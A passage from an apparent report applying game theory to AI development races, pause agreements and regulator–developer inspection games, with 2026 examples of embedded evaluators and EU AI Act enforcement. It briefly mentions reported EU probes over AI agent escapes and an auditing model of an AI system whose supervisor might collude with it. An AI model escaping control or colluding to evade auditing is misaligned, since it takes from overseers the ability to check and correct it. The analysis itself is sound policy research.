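| The players would behave similarly in any game (Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris) | No |
| The players' beliefs nearly agree up to a high order, and neither stops reasoning before the other (Heifetz and Kets) | Yes |

The measure of closeness should fit what the analyst knows. An analyst who has interviewed developers about their beliefs and what they think their rivals believe has the kind of evidence that Weinstein and Yildiz assume. One with good statistics on how often developers face each level of cost can use the prior probabilities. A measure that counts beliefs as close only if they lead to similar behaviour makes predictions continuous by definition, but the analyst then has to find out whether the players' beliefs are that close.

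In Heifetz and Kets's measure of closeness, a type of depth 3 isn't close to a type of depth 4, even if their beliefs agree up to the third order. Types of increasing finite depth also don't approach a standard type that reasons without limit. Heifetz and Kets note that their results don't depend on this second feature, but it matters to anyone applying the results to real people, because a developer that stops after three rounds is a large departure from the standard model. The small departure in the theorems is a developer that reasons without limit but has a distant doubt about whether everyone else does.

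### Applying the theorems to the pause game

In the pause game, 20 rounds of elimination leave racing as the only rationalizable action. Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem therefore guarantees that a sufficiently small error in beliefs about costs can't change this prediction. Heifetz and Kets show that such predictions also survive small errors in beliefs about how deeply others reason. The theorems don't give a bound on these errors, but we can calculate one for the pause game.

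Suppose that every cost is 0.04 higher than the analyst thinks, and that the developers know this. Everyone still races, but elimination now takes 100 rounds. If every cost is 0.05 higher, racing is not dominant for any developer, so elimination never starts, and there is an equilibrium in which both developers pause. Errors at very high orders of belief do not affect the prediction, because n rounds of elimination depend only on the first n orders. For a developer with a cost of 0.52, which needs 11 rounds, only the first 11 orders matter.

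If both developers reason without limit and have mutual belief in this up to order m, at least m + 1 rounds of elimination apply, so an m of 19 is enough to make every type race. If that belief holds only up to order 2, racing may be the only rationalizable action just for costs below 0.15. Heifetz and Kets's result that several actions can be robustly rationalizable doesn't contradict the result for m = 19, since it concerns types for which elimination leaves more than one action.

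Doubt about rationality has a larger effect here than in the email game. If developers have the same confidence in each other's rationality at every order, the cut-offs are the same as in Levin and Zhang's model. At 90% confidence, only developers with costs below 0.5 are forced to race, and it takes 95% confidence to force all of them to race. In the email game, any confidence above 60% was enough.

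Penta's result shows that high-order doubts about payoffs in the pause game can force a developer to race but not to pause. Costs run from 0 to 1, and pausing is dominant only at costs above 1.05, so small changes in belief about costs within that range can never make pausing the only rationalizable action. In the version where high costs are more common, elimination stops early and leaves both actions open to most types, but a high-order suspicion that somebody has a very low cost could still force a developer to race. If the developers can't rule out costs above 1.05, perhaps because a government might impose heavy penalties for early release, high-order suspicions could force them either to race or to pause.

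A prediction of restraint can be robust if the costs are public. Suppose it is common knowledge that both developers have a cost of 0.5. Both racing and both pausing are then strict equilibria, so Heifetz and Kets's theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other. But a developer that moved first, and whose rival could see the move, would pause because its rival would then pause too. Pausing is therefore each developer's Stackelberg action and also its best response to the other's. By Wang's result, the prediction that both will pause holds even if the analyst is wrong about who can observe whom, as long as the costs are in fact common knowledge.

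None of these guarantees covers a developer that stops after three rounds, whose choice at most costs depends on its anchor.

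## Testing a development race that firms can stop

The developers in the pause game choose once, without seeing each other's choice. In a race that lasts for years, a firm can stop partway and its rival can respond. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. *Racing to Ruin* starts from these remarks and examines when firms with such preferences would manage to stop.

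### The ceiling on the race

Two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on how advanced the leader is. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and each keeps earning from the technology it has.

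To find out how far the race can go, Fudenberg and Koh imagine a firm that wrongly assumes, at every moment, that its rival will stay at the rival's current technology level. The firm therefore expects any further progress to put it ahead. It stops once the hazard rate is at least as high as the rate at which its profit would grow if it advanced alone. With parameters from one of their examples, that growth rate is 0.8 and the hazard rate at technology level t is 0.2e^(0.4t), so the firm stops when t = ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5. In a real race the rival keeps up, which makes progress less profitable than this firm thinks.

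If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium the leader goes no further than a ceiling, the level at which the imagined firm would stop. The floor is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point (about 1.9 in the example). Several equilibria can exist between the two. The firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times, both below it. An analyst can therefore predict that the race won't pass the ceiling without predicting who will stop first.

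### How many steps the ceiling needs

The proof works backwards from the case where only one firm is still advancing when it reaches the ceiling. That firm's rival really is frozen, so the imagined firm's calculation is correct for the advancing firm, which stops.

If both firms are still advancing at the ceiling, A can work out that B would respond to a stop by stopping too, which would give A the payoff from both firms staying at the ceiling. A would earn less by continuing, even if B froze. A therefore stops, whatever it thinks B would do if A continued.

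Fudenberg and Koh assume common knowledge of rationality and don't count steps of reasoning, but their two-firm proof only requires that firm B is rational and that firm A believes this. That is one step of belief, compared with 19 for the highest-cost types in the pause game.

A footnote extends the argument to any number of firms. With three, A stops because it expects B and C to stop afterwards. B will stop only if it expects C to stop, so A has to believe that B believes that C is rational. With n firms, the argument needs n − 1 nested beliefs. A race between six firms therefore has the same ceiling as a race between two, but the prediction that they will respect it depends on five nested beliefs instead of one.

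### When news of a stop travels slowly

In the next version of the model, a firm may not find out straight away that its rival has stopped. It detects the stop at a rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until then, it can't tell whether the rival is still advancing.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a race that has already reached the ceiling. A firm's profit grows at rate α = 0.5 from its own progress and shrinks at rate β = 0.25 from its rival's. The hazard rate is λ = 1 and the discount rate is r = 0.1. If we read the unit of time as a year, disaster has a 63% chance of striking within the first year of racing. (These numbers break one of the model's stated conditions, that r exceeds α − β, but none of the values below depends on it.)

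The table gives a firm's expected payoff as a multiple of its current yearly profit when the average delay is two years (ω = 0.5).

| What happens | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms race forever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |
| The firm stops and its rival follows on detecting it | 0.74 + (10 − 0.74)ω/(ω + r + λ + β) | 3.24 |
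| The rival stops now and the firm follows on detecting it | (r + ω)/(r(ω + r + λ − α)) | 5.45 |
| Both firms stop now | 1/r | 10 |

Every formula divides a profit stream by the net rate at which it loses value. When both firms race, for example, discounting and the risk of disaster reduce the stream's value at a rate of 1.1 a year, while growth raises it at 0.25, so the stream is worth 1/0.85. In the third row, ω/(ω + 1.35) is the discount factor for the wait until the rival finds out.

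If both firms are known to be rational, stopping first is better than racing forever when ω is above rα/(λ − α + β), which is 1/15 here, and every equilibrium then ends the race in finite time. When ω is below this threshold, meaning the average delay is more than 15 years, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes and another in which they stop together. The threshold is low because a safe stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race.

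The firms may take a long time to stop, even though that time is finite. Each would rather stop second, since it gains ground until it detects the other's stop, so each may wait for the other to stop first. A general theorem limits how far past the ceiling they can go, but it applies only when detection is fast enough, which in this example means an average delay of less than three weeks. With an average delay of one week, the theorem allows an expected overshoot of up to five months of development.

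### A rival that may never stop

A firm may also fear that its rival is a committed racer. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, used a similar player to resolve a paradox about a chain store that faces a series of potential competitors. Each competitor earns 0 if it stays out. If it enters, it earns b (between 0 and 1) when the store gives way and b − 1 when the store fights. Fighting costs the store money, so it won't fight the last competitor. Fighting the second-to-last would then deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor, so they all enter and the store always gives way. Reinhard Selten, who posed the paradox, pointed out that a real store would surely try to look tough.

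Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the store is tough, meaning that it enjoys fighting. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight early entrants, because giving way would reveal that it is ordinary. The nth entrant from the end stays out if it thinks the probability of a tough store is above bⁿ. With b = 1/2, 20 possible entrants and a 10% chance of a tough store, the first 17 stay out, contrary to the prediction from backward induction.

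The chain store profits from a reputation for fighting because it scares competitors away. In an AI race, though, a firm with a reputation for never stopping gives its rival a reason to keep racing, which is bad for both firms.

Some economists doubt that such players exist. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) calls their plausibility "somewhat questionable", because it is unclear whether they could be maximising any reasonable payoff, and builds a reputation model from strategic players instead. In the AI race, a strategic firm could easily behave like a committed racer. In the example, a firm that believes the hazard rate is 0.45 instead of 1 will think progress is worth the risk, because its profit grows at 0.5, and will continue even after its rival stops.

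A firm that expects the danger to outlast the race will also keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the risk persists after everyone has stopped, a firm should compare the growth of its profit with the growth of the hazard, not with the hazard's level. If the hazard is constant, the firm therefore never gains by stopping. If either firm is wrong, its mistake is about payoffs, and evidence about the danger might change its mind. The same evidence would not change the mind of a firm that races regardless.

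#### Two ways to stop

Let ℓ be the odds that the rival is rational, meaning the probability that it is rational divided by the probability that it is a committed racer. Stopping when the rival is a committed racer lowers a firm's payoff by 1.18 − 0.74, or 0.44. Whether this risk is worth taking depends on what a rational rival would do.

If a rational rival will stop only after detecting that the other firm has stopped, stopping first gains 3.24 − 1.18, or 2.07. This is worthwhile when 2.07ℓ is at least 0.44, so ℓ must be at least 0.211, which corresponds to a probability of 17%.

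If rational firms plan to stop at the same moment, a firm is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. Waiting for confirmation gives it 5.45 instead of 10 if the rival is rational, a loss of 4.55, but avoids a loss of 0.44 if the rival is a committed racer. Stopping as planned is therefore better when ℓ, the odds that the rival is rational, is at least 0.096, which is a probability of 9%.

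These two thresholds create three zones of trust:

- Below 0.096, every equilibrium is a race to ruin.
- From 0.096 to 0.211, rational firms may stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- Above 0.211, stopping together is still an equilibrium, and the probability that two rational firms both race forever is at most (0.211/ℓ)².

The last formula limits the probability that two rational firms both race forever. Let s be the probability that a rational A never stops unless B does. However long the race has gone on, B's odds that A is rational are then at least ℓs. If ℓs is above 0.211, B does better by stopping first, so B eventually stops. Both firms can race forever only if s is at most 0.211/ℓ for each, so the probability that both do is at most (0.211/ℓ)². At even odds, this limit is 4.4%. If each firm gives its rival only a 20% chance of being rational, the odds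 are 0.25 and the limit is 71%, so odds just above the 0.211 threshold do little to guarantee that the race stops.

The thresholds are low because one mistake leads to far more regret than the other. A firm's regret is 2.07 if it mistakes a rational rival for a committed racer when that rival is waiting for someone to go first, but only 0.44 if it stops because it wrongly trusts a committed racer.

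But these thresholds describe what rational firms do, not whether disaster happens. A single committed racer makes disaster certain. If each firm has a 50% chance of being one, at least one is a committed racer in 75% of cases. Rational firms can coordinate at 9% trust, but a report of that result should also state that both firms are rational less than 1% of the time at that level.

### How faster detection can make things worse

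The table shows that detecting each other's stops sooner doesn't always make it easier for firms to stop. It uses odds of 0.09 that the rival is rational, which is a probability of 8.3%.

| Average delay | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to go first | Outcome for rational firms at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.074 | 0.431 | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
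| 2 years | 0.096 | 0.211 | Racing forever is the only outcome |
| 1 year | 0.139 | 0.124 | Racing forever is the only outcome |
| 6 months | 0.227 | 0.086 | One firm can go first and the other follow |

When detection is faster, a firm loses less by racing on until it confirms that its rival has stopped. This makes racing on more tempting, so firms need more trust to stop together. At odds of 0.09, they can no longer do so once ω passes 0.43, an average delay of 28 months. Faster detection also makes stopping first more rewarding, because a rational rival follows sooner. At the same odds, stopping first becomes worthwhile only when ω passes 1.79, an average delay of just under seven months, so no rational firm stops when ω is between 0.43 and 1.79.

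The coordination that returns is worse than what was lost. Stopping together ends the danger at once, but if one firm stops first and the other takes six months on average to notice, there is a one-in-three chance of disaster before the second firm stops. The guarantee that firms will stop is also weak, since with that six-month delay the formula still allows a 90% chance that two rational firms race forever, and even with instant detection it allows a 30% chance.

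Transparency cannot completely replace trust. Even with instant detection, a firm needs odds of at least 0.049 (a probability of 4.7%) to go first. If ω is below 1/15, a firm will not go first, however much trust it has.

### A rival that reasons a few steps

The trust zones test doubt about a rival's rationality. In this model, a committed racer doesn't respond to anything, and a rational firm reasons without limit. Fudenberg and Koh don't consider a rival that is rational but reasons only a few steps, although one can use their payoffs to work out how it would behave.

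We can use the level-k model with a committed racer as the level-0 anchor and an average delay of two years. A level-1 firm expects its rival to race forever, so it races. If it detects that its rival has stopped, it stops too, because stopping is then its best action whatever it believed before.

A level-2 firm expects its rival to follow, so it stops at once, because it can get 3.24 by stopping and only 1.18 by racing. A level-3 firm expects its rival to stop at once and does the same. The race ends in ruin only when both firms are level-1. If the anchor is a firm that stops at once, firms at every level stop.

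If the average detection delay is more than 15 years, more reasoning doesn't help. A level-2 firm then prefers to race even though it knows that its rival would eventually follow, and so does every higher level. If the anchor stops at once, every level still stops. When detection is this slow, the anchor alone therefore determines whether firms stop, and two levels of reasoning are no longer enough.

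Whether a rival is shallow or committed to racing can change what a firm should do. Suppose a firm sees a 5% chance that its rival will stop at once, a 15% chance that it is a level-1 rival that will follow, and an 80% chance that it is a committed racer. Compared with racing until it detects a stop, stopping now gains 4.55 in the first case and 2.07 in the second, and loses 0.44 in the third. Stopping gains 0.19 on average, so the firm should stop. An analyst who counted the level-1 rival as another committed racer would calculate an average loss of 0.19 and predict a race.

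Doubts about higher-order beliefs also matter less for stopping first than for stopping together. A firm that thinks its rival is rational with probability 1/2 expects a payoff of 1.99 from stopping first, even if it is sure that the rival distrusts it completely. A rational rival will follow once it learns of the stop, regardless of its earlier distrust. To stop together, each firm must expect the other to stop at the same moment, which depends on what the other expects in turn.

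Rivals who reason shallowly are a greater danger when there are more of them. Suppose three firms see every stop immediately, again with a committed racer as the anchor. If A stops and B and C are at level 1, neither follows, because each thinks the other will never stop. A level-2 firm expects this, so it won't stop first either. A level-3 firm will, because it expects two level-2 rivals that will each stop, believing the other will follow. In general, the first of n firms to stop must be at level n or higher. If players' levels follow the distribution that Camerer, Ho and Chong suggest, with an average of 1.5 steps, fewer than one in 200 players reaches level 6, the minimum for stopping first among six firms. A well-advised firm might see the pattern without working through every step, but it would also have to believe that its rivals had seen it.

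### Pauses that firms can reverse

The ceiling depends on stops being permanent. If a firm could restart, its rival could no longer assume it would stay stopped, and the backward induction would fail at the first step. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months after the first paper, models this case. Two firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard either rises with the distance from the threshold or stays constant.

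Firms race when they develop at speed 1, and they pace when they both stay level with the threshold. In the simplest case, the hazard rate has the same value λ anywhere above the threshold. If firms see each other's capabilities immediately and respond only to the current state of the race, the outcome depends on two cut-offs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can't sustain permanent pacing.
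- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing in every situation isn't.

When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

They then add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals can't see the capability and it produces neither profit nor risk. With invented values of α = 0.5, β = 0.25, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the cut-offs are 0.125 and 0.25. At a hazard of 0.15, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most 1.2 years. At 0.2 the lag can be up to 4.5 years, and at 0.25 or above it can be any length. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

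In *Racing to Ruin*, when firms are known to be rational, slow detection therefore adds a bad equilibrium but leaves the good one in place. In the middle range of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, however, a long enough lag removes the good equilibrium, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten this lag.

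#### Restraint that depends on a threat

The two models also require different beliefs. In the middle range, each unit of capability that a firm gives up lowers the logarithm of its profit by α and its accumulated hazard by at most λ/(1 − g). At a hazard of 0.2, these reductions are 0.5 and at most 0.4. Racing is therefore the best response to any rival whose path is fixed, including one that paces forever. When firms see each other's capabilities only after a lag, each holds back because it expects the other to race if it discovers cheating.

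As a result, every level above 0 races, whether level 0 always races or always paces. Higher levels show restraint only if level 0 is a player that paces on condition that its rival does. An executive who thinks of a rival as simply reckless or simply cautious will therefore race in the middle range, however carefully the executive reasons from there. In the race that firms can't restart, by contrast, two levels were enough to produce restraint from either starting assumption when news travelled fast enough.

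*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no committed racers, but we can add one to the invented example at a hazard of 0.2. A firm can race immediately, or it can pace until it sees its rival racing and then race too. With a one-year lag in detection, pacing loses 0.79 compared with racing immediately if the rival is a committed racer, and gains 1.24 if the rival also paces conditionally. The firm therefore needs to be at least 39% confident that its rival will pace conditionally. With a three-month lag, it needs only 13%. Seeing capabilities sooner always lowers the trust required in this example, because it reduces both the loss from misplaced trust and the gain from cheating. The example therefore has no harmful range of detection speeds like the one in *Racing to Ruin*.

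A threat to resume racing also has to be credible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a scenario in which a race from the start of a pause carries an 80% risk, compared with 2.3% for cooperating through the whole 36-month pause. At that point, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume racing if a rival broke the pause, so its threat is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race safer, which makes the threat credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. In a milder version where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so much less that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

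In that scenario, the threat of retaliation would deter a rival from the first day if the rival expects the leader to retaliate automatically, but not if it works out what the leader would prefer to do. One more step of reasoning can therefore break an agreement that a player who reasons less deeply would have kept.

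## Testing an inspection game between regulator and developer

Developers that don't trust one another may still accept an outside inspector that checks all of them. The inspector rarely has the staff to check everything, and a developer that expects no check may be tempted to break the rules. Von Stengel (2014) defines inspection games as models in which an inspector with limited resources verifies that another party meets legal obligations it has an incentive to violate. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s and survey later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Some models treat an inspection as a statistical test on data that the inspected party may have falsified. Others are about timing, such as a classic game by Dresher in which the inspector has to spread a fixed number of inspections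 over a larger number of periods.

### An example with invented payoffs

In the following invented example, a regulator decides whether to inspect a developer. The developer decides whether to comply with a safety rule, without knowing whether an inspection is coming. An inspection always finds any violation and stops it in time to prevent harm.

| Developer's action | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
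|---|---|---|
| Comply | Developer 0, regulator −1 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |
| Violate | Developer −4, regulator −1 | Developer 2, regulator −4 |

Let q be the probability the developer gives to an inspection. Violating earns the developer 2(1 − q) − 4q, or 2 − 6q, so its threshold belief is q = 1/3, below which it does better to violate. Let v be the probability the regulator gives to a violation. Not inspecting earns the regulator −4v and inspecting earns it −1, so its threshold belief is v = 1/4, above which it does better to inspect.

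The only equilibrium is mixed. The regulator inspects with probability 1/3 and earns −1 on average, while the developer violates with probability 1/4 and earns 0 on average. Elimination removes nothing, because every action is a best response to some belief. As with the two data centres earlier, a small error in either player's belief is enough to change that player's action.

### Play by level

Suppose a level-0 player on either side chooses each action with equal probability. A level-1 developer expects an inspection half the time, so it complies. A level-1 regulator expects a violation half the time, so it inspects. Each higher level chooses its best response to the level below it on the other side.

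| Level | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | Inspects |
| 2 | Complies | Does not inspect |
| 3 | Violates | Does not inspect |
| 4 | Violates | Inspects |
| 5 | Complies | Inspects |

Level 5 plays the same way as level 1, so the pattern repeats every four levels, and misjudging the rival by four levels does no harm above level 0. Misjudging the rival by one level reverses a player's best action half the time, and misjudging it by two levels always does. For example, a level-3 developer violates because it thinks the regulator is at level 2. If the regulator is really at level 4, it inspects, and the developer's regret is 4. The regulator's worst mistake is leaving a violator uninspected, which loses it 3, compared with 1 for inspecting a compliant developer.

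As in the game of chicken, the cycle disappears in the cognitive hierarchy model. With an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, every developer above level 0 complies, and only regulators at levels 0 and 1 ever inspect. Developers violate 11% of the time, compared with 25% in equilibrium, and regulators inspect 45% of the time, compared with 33%.

### How people respond to penalties

The equilibrium also predicts that a larger fine reduces inspections but not violations. The developer's violation rate has to keep the regulator indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so it depends only on the regulator's payoffs. If a caught violation costs the developer 8 instead of 4, the equilibrium inspection rate falls from 1/3 to 1/5, but the developer still violates a quarter of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies an inspection game to an AI system and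 its auditor, calls this the "paradox of penalties". In laboratory experiments that it cites, higher punishment does reduce inspection as predicted, but offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

Shallow reasoning could produce that response. A level-1 developer expects an inspection half the time, so it violates if the penalty for getting caught is less than 2 and complies if it is more. A habit of avoiding large losses would produce much the same behavior.

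*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested an inspection game in which standard theory predicts that fines deter violations and that bonuses for compliance encourage violations. Theory can predict this when one player pays the fine or bonus to the other. In the example above, a regulator that had to pay a bonus of 1 to any developer it found complying would be less willing to inspect, and the equilibrium violation rate would rise from 25% to 40%. If the regulator instead collected a fine worth 1 to it, the rate would fall to 20%. In the experiment, fines did deter violations.

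In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (2014), the same team had employers and employees play the game repeatedly. When employers could punish or reward only after an inspection, both methods reduced shirking equally well. When they could do so without inspecting, rewards worked better, and employers who could use both methods mainly used rewards. Regulators and AI developers also deal with each other repeatedly, so the mixed equilibrium of a single round may predict their behavior poorly.

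### Announcing an inspection rate

A violation rate of one in four developers would be very high. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on inspection strategy, notes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases and examines which strategies deter the rest. One answer, discussed by Avenhaus and colleagues, is for the inspector to announce a strategy and commit to it. A developer that believes the announcement can compare the announced inspection rate with its threshold of 1/3 without having to guess how the regulator reasons.

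If the regulator announces that it will inspect with probability 34%, violating earns the developer 2 − 6 × 0.34 = −0.04, so a developer that reasons and believes the announcement complies. The regulator then earns −0.34, better than the −1 it gets in equilibrium. If the developer instead ignores the announcement and violates at random, the regulator still pays for its inspections and misses a violation 33% of the time, so it earns −1.66. Always inspecting would earn the regulator −1 against either developer.

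If a share s of developers choose at random, the regulator earns −0.34 − 1.32s from the announcement, which is better than −1 as long as s is below 1/2. The same cut-off applies to any announced rate between 1/3 and 1. When half of all developers choose at random and the rest comply, a quarter of them violate. This matches the regulator's threshold belief, at which its expected payoff is the same however often it inspects.

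Disbelief hurts the regulator more than randomness does. A developer that expects the regulator to carry out only three-quarters of the announced inspections estimates q at 25.5% and violates every time, which gives the regulator a payoff of −2.98. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach note that authorities usually publicise their sanctions, but how intensively they monitor is much harder to observe. A developer may therefore know the exact fine and still be badly wrong about q.

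The developer may also dismiss the regulator's announcement as a bluff, like the leader's empty threat to resume racing, if it realises that the regulator saves 1 by not inspecting a developer that has decided to comply. The remedy therefore requires the developer to believe that something binds the regulator to its word, in place of a belief about how deeply the regulator reasons.

In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study an inspector that interacts with the same party over time. In the inspector's best equilibrium, it inspects on a predictable cycle and suspends inspections while the other party reports its own non-compliance and pays fines. The inspector would do better still if it could commit to random inspections. But *Commitment versus Flexibility* finds that binding an authority to a uniform policy, though it deters violations, leads to more enforcement than the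 authority would choose if it could respond to the actual level of non-compliance.

Another way to restore commitment, according to *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, is to delegate monitoring to a supervisor with separate rewards, although the supervisor might collude with the party it monitors. Large rewards can also backfire. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* reaches the conclusion in its title for an inspector that moves first. In the invented example, this could happen if each violation caught were worth more than 8 to the regulator. The regulator would then do better to announce an inspection rate just below 1/3 and catch violators than to announce one just above 1/3 and deter them.

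Real inspections also miss things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor that examines 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an examined control with probability 0.8. Its chance of catching any given deficiency is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. In the inspection game, the developer must believe that its chance of being caught exceeds 1/3 to be deterred. If inspections detected violations with probability 0.8, the regulator would have to announce an inspection rate above 42%, and a rate of 34% would not deter a developer that did the calculation. If they detected violations with probability 0.32, even a certain inspection would fall just short of deterring the developer. The regulator can raise the developer's belief about detection by inspecting better as well as more often.

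### Planning for a developer that makes mistakes

Security games are a related family of models in which a defender with limited guards or patrols commits to a random schedule, and an attacker learns the schedule before choosing a target. Researchers in this field often plan against an attacker that doesn't choose perfectly. A common model is quantal response, in which a player makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. For the developer in the example, the odds of violating rather than complying would be

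exp(λ(2 − 6q)),

where λ measures how carefully it chooses. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a perfect best response. A developer that would lose 1 by violating does so 27% of the time at λ = 1 and 5% of the time at λ = 3.

The table gives the regulator's average payoff from four announced rates, again with inspections that always detect a violation.

| Developer | 34% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
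|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and believes the announcement | −0.34 | −0.50 | −0.70 | −1 |
| Reasons but expects three-quarters of the announced rate | −2.98 | −0.50 | −0.70 | −1 |
| Makes few mistakes (λ = 3) | −1.58 | −0.59 | −0.70 | −1 |
| Makes many mistakes (λ = 1) | −1.63 | −1.04 | −0.82 | −1 |
| Violates at random | −1.66 | −1.50 | −1.30 | −1 |

The 34% inspection rate does almost as badly against a fairly careful developer as against a random one. At that rate, a violation lowers the developer's payoff by only 0.04 on average, so a developer prone to mistakes that lose it little will violate nearly half the time. Announcing 50% instead of 34% lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.16 if the developer reasons perfectly and believes the announcement, but it protects the regulator against both moderate disbelief and occasional error. The regulator should prefer 50% if it sees more than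 a 6% chance that a developer will discount the announcement by a quarter.

An analyst who varied only the developer's depth of reasoning would not have found this weakness. A developer at any level above 0 complies with a believable 34% inspection rate, because finding the best response to a known probability takes one step of reasoning. The weakness arises because the developer loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly when the inspection rate is just above the threshold.

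### Inspectors in 2026

The outside evaluators now working inside AI companies don't fit the example well. The developer invites them, agrees on what they will examine and knows when they will arrive, so there is little doubt that an inspection will happen. The uncertainty is about what they can detect and what will happen if they find something.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR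 may question in public. METR could share its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The nonprofit Transluce describes its six-week project in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has access to a handful of models, which it says is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, though its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected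 in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper.

The European Commission is closer to the regulator in the example because it can impose penalties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In the example, a developer loses twice as much from a detected violation as it gains from an undetected one. A large firm would face the same ratio if it stood to gain 1.5% of turnover from a violation but, if caught, had to give up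 that gain and pay the maximum fine. It would then comply only if it thought the chance of detection was at least 1/3.

A developer can't tell from the law how likely an inspection is. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when other information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, but sets no frequency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the office, when it evaluates a model, to demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

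So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It describes technical compliance dialogues as its first tool, with formal powers in reserve. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported plans for formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within the month. Staffing may limit how many such cases the Commission can pursue. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A developer that reads about the staffing and one that reads about the planned proceedings could reasonably arrive at values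 of q on opposite sides of the threshold.

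## Measuring how deeply people reason and what they expect of others

So far we have chosen every player's level and beliefs ourselves. To estimate them in real people, economists pay subjects to play simple games and work backwards from their choices. They usually withhold the results until the end to see how people reason without experience of the game.

### Three games

In the number-guessing game, often called the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100. Whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins a prize. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, so level-1 players pick about 33, level-2 players about 22 and level-3 players about 15. Repeatedly eliminating dominated choices leads to 0. According to Alaoui and Penta, experiments since Rosemarie Nagel's in 1995 have found that choices cluster around particular numbers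 and the clusters move down when the fraction is lower.

The clusters suggest that people reason in steps, but it is hard to infer a person's level from a single number. Someone who picks 33 is at level 1 if their anchor is 50 and at level 2 if it is 75. Some people also get the best response wrong. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), 72 subjects played one round against nine computerised opponents that they knew would pick at random. Only 59 chose a best response, even though they did not have to guess how their opponents reasoned.

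Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed the *11–20 Money Request Game* to avoid these problems. Each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who ignores the other player will ask for 20, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17.

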